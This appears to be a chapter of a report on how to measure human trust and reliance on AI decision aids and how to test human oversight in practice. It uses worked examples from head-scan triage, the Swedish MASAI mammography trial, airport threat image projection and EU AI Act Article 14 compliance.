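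Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes the person's intentions and, through them, their behaviour. Other factors can interfere at each step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

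They then distinguish several ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

- *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.
- *Functional specificity* is how far trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes.
- *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations.

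Calibration on average is not enough, because the tool finds 95% of bleeds overall but only half of the faint ones. A clinician who expects it to find 95% of bleeds on any kind of scan is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. This clinician overestimates the tool on faint bleeds, where the patient most needs the clinician to look carefully. If the clinician still expects 95% the night after an update cuts the overall rate to 92%, their trust also lacks temporal specificity.

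In Lee and See's account, people base their trust in a system on what it has achieved (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) summarises a later model by Schlicker and colleagues, in which users cannot see a system's actual trustworthiness and have to judge it from cues. Their judgement is accurate only if the system provides relevant cues and the users notice and use them. Some cues, such as interface design, may have little to do with the system's quality.

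A person can also trust a good system for a bad reason. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that, under one definition, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A clinician who trusts an accurate tool because its screen looks professional would also trust an inaccurate tool with the same screen. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy the tool is and checking whether people's reliance changes too.

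The largest shift in research on trust has been from studying attitudes to studying behaviour. Many researchers now study "appropriate reliance", which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* adds that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way. One common measure of both is how often people follow the AI's advice.

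### Two operators who accept equally often

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. Rejecting its answer means giving the opposite one. Operator A accepts 95% of its answers at random. Operator B accepts 99% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Over 10,000 questions, they would on average do the following:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 9,025 | 9,405 |
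| Right answers rejected | 475 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 475 | 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 25 | 400 |
| **Share of answers accepted** | **95%** | **95.05%** |
| **Final decisions that are right** | **90.5%** | **98.05%** |

Operator A accepts 95% of the answers from an AI that is 95% accurate, which looks like perfect calibration, but A is wrong almost twice as often as the AI would be alone. Operator B removes 61% of the AI's errors. The two operators might still give the AI the same score on a questionnaire.

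Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for someone who, like A, cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones:

share of final decisions that are right = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p),

where a is the share of answers the person accepts and p is the AI's accuracy. For A, this gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Their results also imply that a person who accepts 95% of this AI's answers could be right anywhere between 90% and 100% of the time, depending on which answers they accept. An average level of trust or reliance therefore says little about safety.

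The example is simpler than most real decisions. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer may choose another wrong one, so spotting the AI's errors is no longer enough to ensure a correct decision.

### Four ways to measure trust

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How a person feels about the system as a whole | Whether that feeling fits the case at hand |
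| Stated probability | How likely the person thinks the AI is to be right on a given case | Whether the person acts on the estimate |
| Reliance | What the person does with the AI's output | The reason, since trust, hurry and habit can look alike |
| Physiological signals | Changes in attention or stress from moment to moment | Whether trust caused the change |

Questionnaires are a cheap and common way to measure trust. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers in these industries mostly measure people's interaction with AI through users' own perceptions and attitudes. But questionnaires typically cover the system in general, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that calibration is a relationship between trust and actual capability. A trust score alone therefore does not show whether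 trust is calibrated.

Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance, so a hospital that aimed for high reliance scores might discourage clinicians from looking at scans themselves.

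A trusting attitude does not always make people careless. Lee and See cite an experiment on automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

Stated probabilities allow a direct comparison with the facts. Before seeing whether the tool was right, the clinician says how likely it is to be right on this scan. An analyst can then calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the tool was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. On the 1,000 bleeds, a clinician who always says 95% scores

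0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475.

A clinician who can recognise the difficult scans, and says 100% for the 900 clear bleeds and 50% for the 100 faint ones, scores

0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025.

Both clinicians expect 95% on average, but the one who knows where the tool fails gets a better score. However, people do not always act on the probabilities they state. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants' estimates of the chance that a defendant would be rearrested did not map consistently onto their yes-or-no predictions. Asking for a probability on every scan would also take time and might make clinicians think harder than they usually do.

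Reliance is the easiest to observe, because software can record every acceptance and rejection. Researchers often report how frequently people agree with the AI or how frequently they change their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the person was right to agree or to change their mind, as Raees and Papangelis note and the two operators illustrate.

Physiological signals include heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements. They can register changes within seconds without interrupting the work, but a faster heartbeat may come from a heavy workload or a very sick patient rather than a change in trust. Eye tracking is probably the most useful for the hospital because it could show that a clinician approved a report without looking at the scan. It can't show whether a clinician who looked at a faint bleed recognised it.

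### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

To judge reliance on an AI, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. The researchers then calculate two rates from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

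*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all such cases.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

RSR = cases where the person kept their own answer ÷ all such cases.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

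Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure with about 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, on a questionnaire from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
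| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant, and the fall in RSR was not significant. Trust scores from the questionnaire were almost the same in both groups, so they did not reflect the change. Because the participants did barely better than chance at the task, the results may not apply to experts.

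*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree, and RAIR and RSR leave those cases out. This gap is serious for safety because when both miss a bleed, the patient goes home with a clear report. In the Stockholm study, about 4% of bleeds were missed by both the first reader and Aidoc's tool, and a reader with perfect scores on both rates could still have missed them. A hospital should use the rates to understand how clinicians respond to advice, alongside its count of missed bleeds.

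The method also requires people to make a first decision before they see the AI's recommendation, which they may not do in ordinary work. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people see the recommendation from the start, and that those who commit to an answer first may cling to it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two mistakes that simple error counts mix together: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as

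γ = P(the person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own).

They then compare four average scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, and makes the best possible choice between the answers.
- R(γ) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person does.
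- B is the real person's score.

The two losses are fractions of what an ideal combination could gain:

reliance loss = (R − R(γ)) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R(γ) − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

Suppose the clinician and the tool disagree on 100 scans. The tool is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans and 10 of the 50 blurred ones, so always following it gives R₀ = 55 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on sharp scans and the clinician on blurred ones, which gives 45 + 40 = 85. The real clinician follows the tool on 40 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones but can't tell which of its answers are right within either group, and so can expect 65 right answers. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the tool 60 times would get 79.

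The reliance loss is therefore (85 − 79) ÷ 30 = 20%, and the discrimination loss is (79 − 65) ÷ 30 = 47%. Teaching this clinician to notice blurred scans would address the larger discrimination loss, whereas telling them to trust the tool less would address only the reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

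The ideal score is hard to estimate because almost every case in such an experiment is unique. Guo and colleagues mainly used a generous estimate, which makes the room for improvement look larger, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one. Their framework also lets researchers score a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm, which would be necessary in a safety assessment.

More recent measures focus on discrimination. Schoeffer and colleagues score reliance from 0 to 1 by where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for the share of answers they accept. Operator A scores 0.05 and Operator B scores 0.81. However, a person who accepts half of the answers at random scores 0.5, so comparing people who accept at very different rates is risky.

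*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) avoids that problem by using signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The calculation needs the share of the AI's errors that a person corrects (H) and the share of its right answers that they wrongly change (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Anyone who accepts answers at random scores 0, however many they accept. Operator A changes 5% of right and wrong answers alike, and so scores 0. Operator B corrects 80% of the errors and changes 1% of the right answers, for a score of 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.17. A companion figure, the criterion, measures how readily the person overrules the AI.

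A clinician who distrusted every answer would score well on a test that counted only corrected errors, so the test must also include surprising answers that are correct. It needs many errors too. A clinician who catches all three errors in a short test would get an infinite score, so analysts add half a case to the number caught and one case to the total, which gives 3.5 out of 4.

### Trust as a distribution

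Even a good measure of discrimination can hide variation if it averages over very different situations. Bach and colleagues warn that AI whose output varies may leave users unsure when to trust it. A single trust score cannot help these users because it does not show how errors are distributed across situations.

Suppose a chat assistant answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. It might be 95% reliable on every question. Or it might always be right on 90% of questions, and right only half the time on the other 10%. A cautious clinician asks each question twice, and accepts an answer that comes back the same. If the two answers are independent attempts at the same question, the assistant is wrong both times on

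0.05² = 0.25% of questions in the first case, and

0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of questions in the second.

The average accuracy is the same, but the clinician's precaution lets through ten times as many errors. To use the assistant safely, the clinician needs to know that it is dependable on most questions but close to guessing on a few, and preferably which questions those are.

An assessor's confidence can hide the same kind of difference. Two assessors both expect the hospital to miss 3% of bleeds. One is almost certain that the true rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%. The other gives a 90% probability to a rate of 2% and a 10% probability to a rate of 12%, perhaps because the tool might fail badly on a new scanner. The average is again

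0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

But the second assessor sees a one-in-ten chance that the hospital will miss 12% of bleeds, twice the rate at which it should suspend the tool. This unlikely but dangerous end of the distribution, called the tail, should affect the decision to use the tool much more than the average does.

A useful description of trust would therefore give the expected performance, the performance in each important condition, and the probability that the result is bad enough to require action. The hospital's requirement partly does this by setting one limit for all scans and another for any type of shift. A clinician could work with a summary such as "reliable on sharp scans, no better than chance on blurred ones", without the full mathematics.

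### Ratings that combine many attributes

Some schemes reduce many attributes to one rating. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for industry, worked on methods that score a system on attributes such as accuracy, robustness and explainability and then aggregate the scores. Some questionnaires have a similar structure. The Trust in AI Scale, for example, groups ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance under one overall trust factor.

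The main risk is that strength in one attribute can conceal weakness in another. Two invented tools show how:

| Attribute, scored out of 100 | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 60 |
| Robustness to poor images | 80 | 80 |
| Security | 85 | 85 |
| Explainability | 65 | 95 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** |

Tool Y's clear explanations offset its poor accuracy in the average score, but they do not make up for missing a patient's bleed. The ranking also depends on the weights. Tool X leads by 82 to 76 if accuracy counts double, while Tool Y leads by 83 to 77 if explainability counts double.

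More sophisticated methods can prevent some of this, for instance by setting a minimum for each attribute or letting one very low score pull down the whole rating. The rating is still not a prediction, so if the hospital misses 5% of bleeds next month, nobody can say whether a rating of 80 was right. A stated probability that the tool will meet a named contract, however, can be compared with what happens.

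Composite ratings may still help engineers compare early designs and find weak points, provided they can see the separate scores. *Trust in AI* offers a better model for decisions about use. It keeps a separate score for each contract and combines the scores with an analysis of risks and consequences only when someone has to decide how much human involvement the system needs.

### Whether explanations and confidence displays help

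Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the AI's reasoning makes no sense, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions with and without explanations. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted words helped people accept correct advice but did not help them resist wrong advice.

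*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported a similar result. It tested written explanations with AI advice given either as a single combined recommendation or broken down into parts. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and 3.8 points with the broken-down advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

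Fluent explanations may make errors more convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because they might then stop the user from rejecting good advice.

An explanation can also change how often people overrule the AI without helping them judge when to do so. In an earlier experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues revisit, people overruled the AI more often when the explanation highlighted gendered features and less often when it highlighted only features relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

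One possible reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, while the user needs to know when its answers tend to be right. In another hotel-review experiment they reanalysed, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a heatmap of influential words.

A confidence display addresses that need more directly, if the confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. For example, suppose one tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and gives no useful sign of which answers are wrong. Another makes 80 errors but marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 70 of those it gets wrong. If a clinician decides those 100 cases and gets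 80 right, 30 errors remain in total, 20 from the clinician and 10 from the tool's confident answers. A clinician who always follows the more accurate tool would make 50.

Experiments have not consistently found that showing an AI's confidence or uncertainty helps people calibrate their reliance on it. *Does More Advice Help?* reports that a simple confidence indicator may help, but Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect, along with explanations based on features or examples. They report better results for second opinions and for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first.

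These findings may not apply to clinicians. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used simulated AI. An experienced radiologist might make better use of a confidence score than someone judging hotel reviews, or might ignore it after a month of busy nights. Before paying for either feature, the hospital should check whether its own clinicians catch more of the tool's errors when using it, and whether they also dismiss more correct flags.

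## Testing people and AI together

The head-scan hospital can find out whether a feature helps its clinicians only by watching them use it on scans with known diagnoses. The same test can show whether the clinicians and the tool together stay within the 4% limit on missed bleeds. The test needs careful design, because people work differently when the cases, the pace or the AI's mistakes differ from those of an ordinary week.

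### People, cases and comparisons

The participants should be the people who will use the tool, including trainees and night staff. Results from the department's most enthusiastic specialists, who are easier to test, may not hold for anyone else. In mammography, Povyakalo and colleagues found that the same tool can help some readers and hinder others.

The scans should be consecutive cases from the hospital's own scanners, including blurred ones. If the hospital uses the developer's test images, it learns only how well the tool performs on those images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 in an external test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

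Each scan then needs an answer from a clinician alone, one from the tool alone and one from a clinician using the tool, because all three are needed to compare how well the tool performs with how much it helps its users. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians working through written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would have suggested that the model had little to offer, while testing only the model would have suggested a large benefit that its users did not get. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score is no guide to current models.

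Ideally, each clinician reads every scan twice, once with the tool and once without, several weeks apart, and half of the clinicians start with the tool. If everyone reads unaided first, any improvement from remembering the scans will look like a benefit of the tool.

A cheaper method is to simulate the combination, using old human readings and new AI outputs. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* did this with 257,671 Danish mammograms to estimate what would have happened if AI had replaced the first of two radiologists. Such a simulation can quickly rule out a poor tool, but it cannot show how the remaining radiologist would have reacted to the AI, because the radiologists in the records never saw it.

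The hospital should measure its clinicians' unaided performance before it introduces the tool. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This is only one study, and its design is weak, but if the effect is real, a hospital that waits a year to measure its baseline will make the tool look better than it is.

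### Planting errors without changing behaviour

Bleeds appear on a tenth of the hospital's scans and the tool misses 5% of those bleeds, so a clinician who reads 1,000 ordinary scans will see only about five of the tool's misses. Testers therefore add more, either by using archived scans with bleeds the tool missed or by deleting the tool's flags from scans where it succeeded. Deleting flags is easier, but it makes clinicians seem better at catching the tool's misses than they are, because most bleeds the tool finds are obvious. The bleeds it misses tend to be faint, and people miss faint bleeds too.

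Planting errors also inflates the raw failure rate. Suppose the tool misses half of the bleeds in the test, and clinicians behave as they do under full review, letting through 40% of its misses and dismissing 1% of its correct flags. They will miss

50% × 40% + 50% × 1% = 20.5% of bleeds.

At the tool's real miss rate, the same behaviour gives 2.95%, as before, and this is the figure to compare with the limit. But this correction assumes that clinicians treat each scan as they would at work. Someone who has caught ten of the tool's errors in an hour will probably start checking everything, and the 40% will be too optimistic for an ordinary shift.

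An unusual mix of cases can have a large effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, once with AI support and once without. Radiologists had already judged the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

| | Ordinary screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
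| False alarms, out of 379 healthy cases | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

The experiment also bears on automation bias among professionals. With AI support, the radiologists discriminated better (d′ of about 1.75, versus about 1.33 without it) and raised fewer than half as many false alarms, but they found fewer cancers. They missed 39 that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Taken alone, that loss looks like people trusting the AI when it flagged nothing.

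A plausible explanation is that the AI made the readers more selective. The researchers had set it to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, and its advice may have pulled the readers back towards their usual caution. The AI lowered detection from 81% to 75% in an artificial test, but 75% is still well above the 61% that radiologists achieved at work. Whether the AI led readers to miss cancers therefore depends on which figure is used as the baseline. The experiment does not show how the AI would affect detection in a real screening programme.

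Sánchez reviews smaller studies that offer more direct evidence. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, and wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez considers these studies too limited to show how large or lasting the effect is. They are still a good reason for hospitals not to accept a training certificate in place of a test with planted errors.

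The pace of the test matters as much as the cases. Testing in a quiet room with no queue would measure only full review, not the hurried glance, which misses 5.45% of bleeds. Some sessions should therefore match the workload of a night shift, including a ringing phone.

No single test can include many AI errors and still have a realistic error rate. A sensible compromise is to run a test with a high error rate to estimate how often clinicians correct the AI, then plant a few test scans in ordinary shifts to check whether the estimate holds.

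### Repeated runs and an independent truth

Testers need to run an image classifier with fixed settings only once on each scan. A chat assistant's answers vary, so testers should run it repeatedly on every case before any clinician sees the output.

Suppose testers ask an AI assistant 100 questions, 20 times each. It answers 80 correctly every time, 5 incorrectly every time, and the other 15 correctly in 16 of the 20 runs. A single run would contain about eight errors, five on the questions it always gets wrong and three on the unstable ones. That run's accuracy would be close to the true average of 92%, but about 12 of the 15 unstable questions would look safe because the assistant happened to answer them correctly.

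Freezing one run also gives every clinician in the test the same answer. If that answer is right, 30 clinicians will agree with it and testers will learn nothing about how clinicians handle a wrong one. It is better to give different clinicians different answers, in the proportions in which the assistant produces them, and to add extra sessions with its most harmful answers. But the 20 runs are still only one case, and counting them as 20 overstates the evidence.

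Somebody then has to decide which answers were right, without relying on the clinicians or the AI being tested. For head scans, the correct answers might come from later scans, operations and a panel of experts who see neither the tool's output nor the original report. If the hospital treats the original report as correct, every bleed that the tool finds and the clinician missed counts as a false alarm.

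*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI working alone with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers counted both the cancers that screening found and interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear result.

| | First radiologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
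| Cancers that screening found (about 1,476) | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Interval cancers (about 557) | 39 | 126 |
| All cancers (2,033) | 1,291 | 1,292 |

The totals were equal because the researchers had chosen a threshold at which the AI would match the first radiologists' overall detection rate. But without the two years of follow-up, the comparison would have favoured the radiologists, because they helped to decide which cancers counted. The AI would have appeared to find 79% of cancers and the radiologists 85%.

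### Checklists and experiments

All this takes clinicians' time, specialist knowledge and a stock of scans with known answers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the dilemma this creates for anyone checking compliance with Article 14.

An auditor can easily check whether overseers know about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. But an organisation can satisfy every item on such a checklist while its overseers catch none of the system's errors. The list could also grow without end, since someone can always add another item about overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

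In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers count how many errors they notice and correctly override. This gives direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the result may not apply to another workplace, new staff or the next version of the AI. Nobody has settled how often an organisation should repeat the experiment.

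Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that vague standards could discourage small firms from using AI by leaving them unsure whether they comply, and could let other firms justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger would miss the head-scan hospital's busy night. The checklist gives a clear pass because the clinicians are trained, know about automation bias, can overrule the tool and approve every report, yet their work adds nothing to the detection of bleeds. It would be better to run an experiment when an uncorrected error would be severe, or after any major change to the tool or the staffing. The checklist would remain useful as a first step because it can identify faults such as a missing off switch without an experiment.

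An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published when the AI Act was still a proposal, recommends compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk AI. If oversight cannot prevent a system's biases, it recommends keeping the system out of use in its current form. Article 14 of the Act contains no such requirement. A full trial for every high-risk use would probably be too expensive for small providers, but they could share the cost with their customers. For example, a provider could run one thorough experiment across several hospitals, and each new hospital could then use a short test with planted scans to check that its own clinicians perform within the same range.

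### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is at the expensive end of this scale, and it is the best test so far of whether human involvement can safely vary. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The trial instead used the AI's assessment of each mammogram to decide how many radiologists would read it.

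*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* reports a trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In AI-supported reading, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests.

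The trial had many features of a good joint test. The radiologists were doing their normal work on women who had come for routine screening, and only 0.2% of the women opted out. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. The trial used pathology reports and the regional cancer registry to determine which women had cancer.

The table below shows how the AI-supported group divided in an early safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. It leaves out the 306 women whose examinations the AI failed to score.

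| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reading therefore went to the 7% of women among whom the radiologists found 85% of the cancers. They found six cancers in the lowest-scoring group but may have missed others there. The researchers expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman if they knew her score was low, and designed the trial to use this effect to reduce false alarms. The same effect could also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of interval cancers had come from examinations with a score of 10, so more than half would have had only one reader under the new rule.

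For this reason, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The trial was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, weighing possible extra interval cancers against the saving in radiologists' work. At the control group's rate, that margin would have allowed about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women. The researchers could also have stopped the trial at the safety analysis if the AI-supported group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. That group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

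*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, gives the main results. The table adds the number of readings from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the counts of interval cancers from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

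| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The trial does not establish that AI achieved a 12% reduction, as ecancer reports.

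The gain in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031) but needs careful interpretation. The two groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years.

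Hernström and colleagues report that most of these cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early may well have helped the women. But some might never have caused harm, and every such cancer still raises the measured sensitivity. Sánchez points out that the trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

The reduction in workload is much clearer. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and the false alarm rate was almost the same in both groups.

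The radiologists still did more than confirm the AI's opinion. They were told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of them. No group had AI alone, so it is unknown what a single radiologist contributes at the lowest scores. Gommers said that the trial does not support replacing radiologists. The AI-supported group also had visible risk scores, marks on the images and fewer readings, and nobody can tell from the results which of these helped.

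A hospital elsewhere should be cautious about copying the arrangement, because the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were highly experienced. Radiologists' behaviour may also change. AI support was associated with 20% more cancers found in the safety analysis and 29% more in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become more used to the AI and trusted it more. Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could eventually turn into over-reliance. During the trial, radiologists were assigned by die to read without AI in about half of their sessions, which probably kept them in practice, but routine use would remove those unaided sessions.

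Even so, the result matters for the choice between fixed and performance-based rules, because a strict requirement for two readers would have prohibited an arrangement that met its safety margin with little more than half the readings. The control group also does not seem to have been unusually weak, since double reading had a sensitivity of 73.9% in the Danish study that combined AI with past readings.

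This evidence required more than 100,000 participants and almost five years between the first screening and the main results. Developers can update their software many times in that period. Lång and colleagues plan to store the mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them. That would show what a new version detects, but not how radiologists respond to it.

### Fictional threats at airport checkpoints

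Airport security uses a cheaper method that tests screeners while they do their ordinary work. Threat image projection software inserts a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who stop the bag see a message that the threat was not real, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. Real bombs are too rare to show how well screeners detect them, but the software can insert as many fictional ones as the airport needs.

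When an AI also marks suspicious items, the same records can show what the screener adds. In a hypothetical example, a checkpoint inserts 1,000 fictional threats a month, and an update improves its AI after the first month.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Threats marked by the AI | 900 | 950 |
| Marked threats that screeners stopped | 890 | 945 |
| Unmarked threats that screeners stopped | 45 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
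| **All threats stopped** | **93.5%** | **95.5%** |

Screeners now catch 20% of the threats that the AI misses, down from 45%. A limit on missed threats would not reveal this decline, because the overall result improves. If the AI later fails on a new kind of weapon, the checkpoint will provide much less protection than the overall result indicates.

The software has to insert the threat before the AI analyses the image. Otherwise the AI cannot mark it, and screeners learn that unmarked bags are the ones to search.

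Even in a well-designed system, screeners may come to recognise the fictional images or notice that an item looks pasted in. The images also make screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would, which probably keeps them alert. The measured detection rate therefore applies to a checkpoint that keeps using the software, and may be too high for one that switches it off. The airport also has to count needless searches of ordinary bags, since a screener who stopped every bag would never miss a threat.

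The head-scan hospital could adapt the method by adding archived scans to the clinicians' queue. Planting one for every 100 real scans would add 100 a year, which would take clinicians five hours in total at three minutes each. If half of them were bleeds that the tool had missed, clinicians would see twice as many such cases a year, and the hospital would know the right answer for every planted scan. The clinicians must be told that some scans are planted, but not which ones, and the system must intercept each report on a planted scan before anyone acts on it. Planting false AI advice on a real patient's scan would be unacceptable because the test could harm the patient.

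### Exams for air traffic control

Air traffic controllers train and qualify partly on simulators, which let testers create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. AI is moving into air traffic control. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has launched an $875 million effort to make American airspace more efficient.

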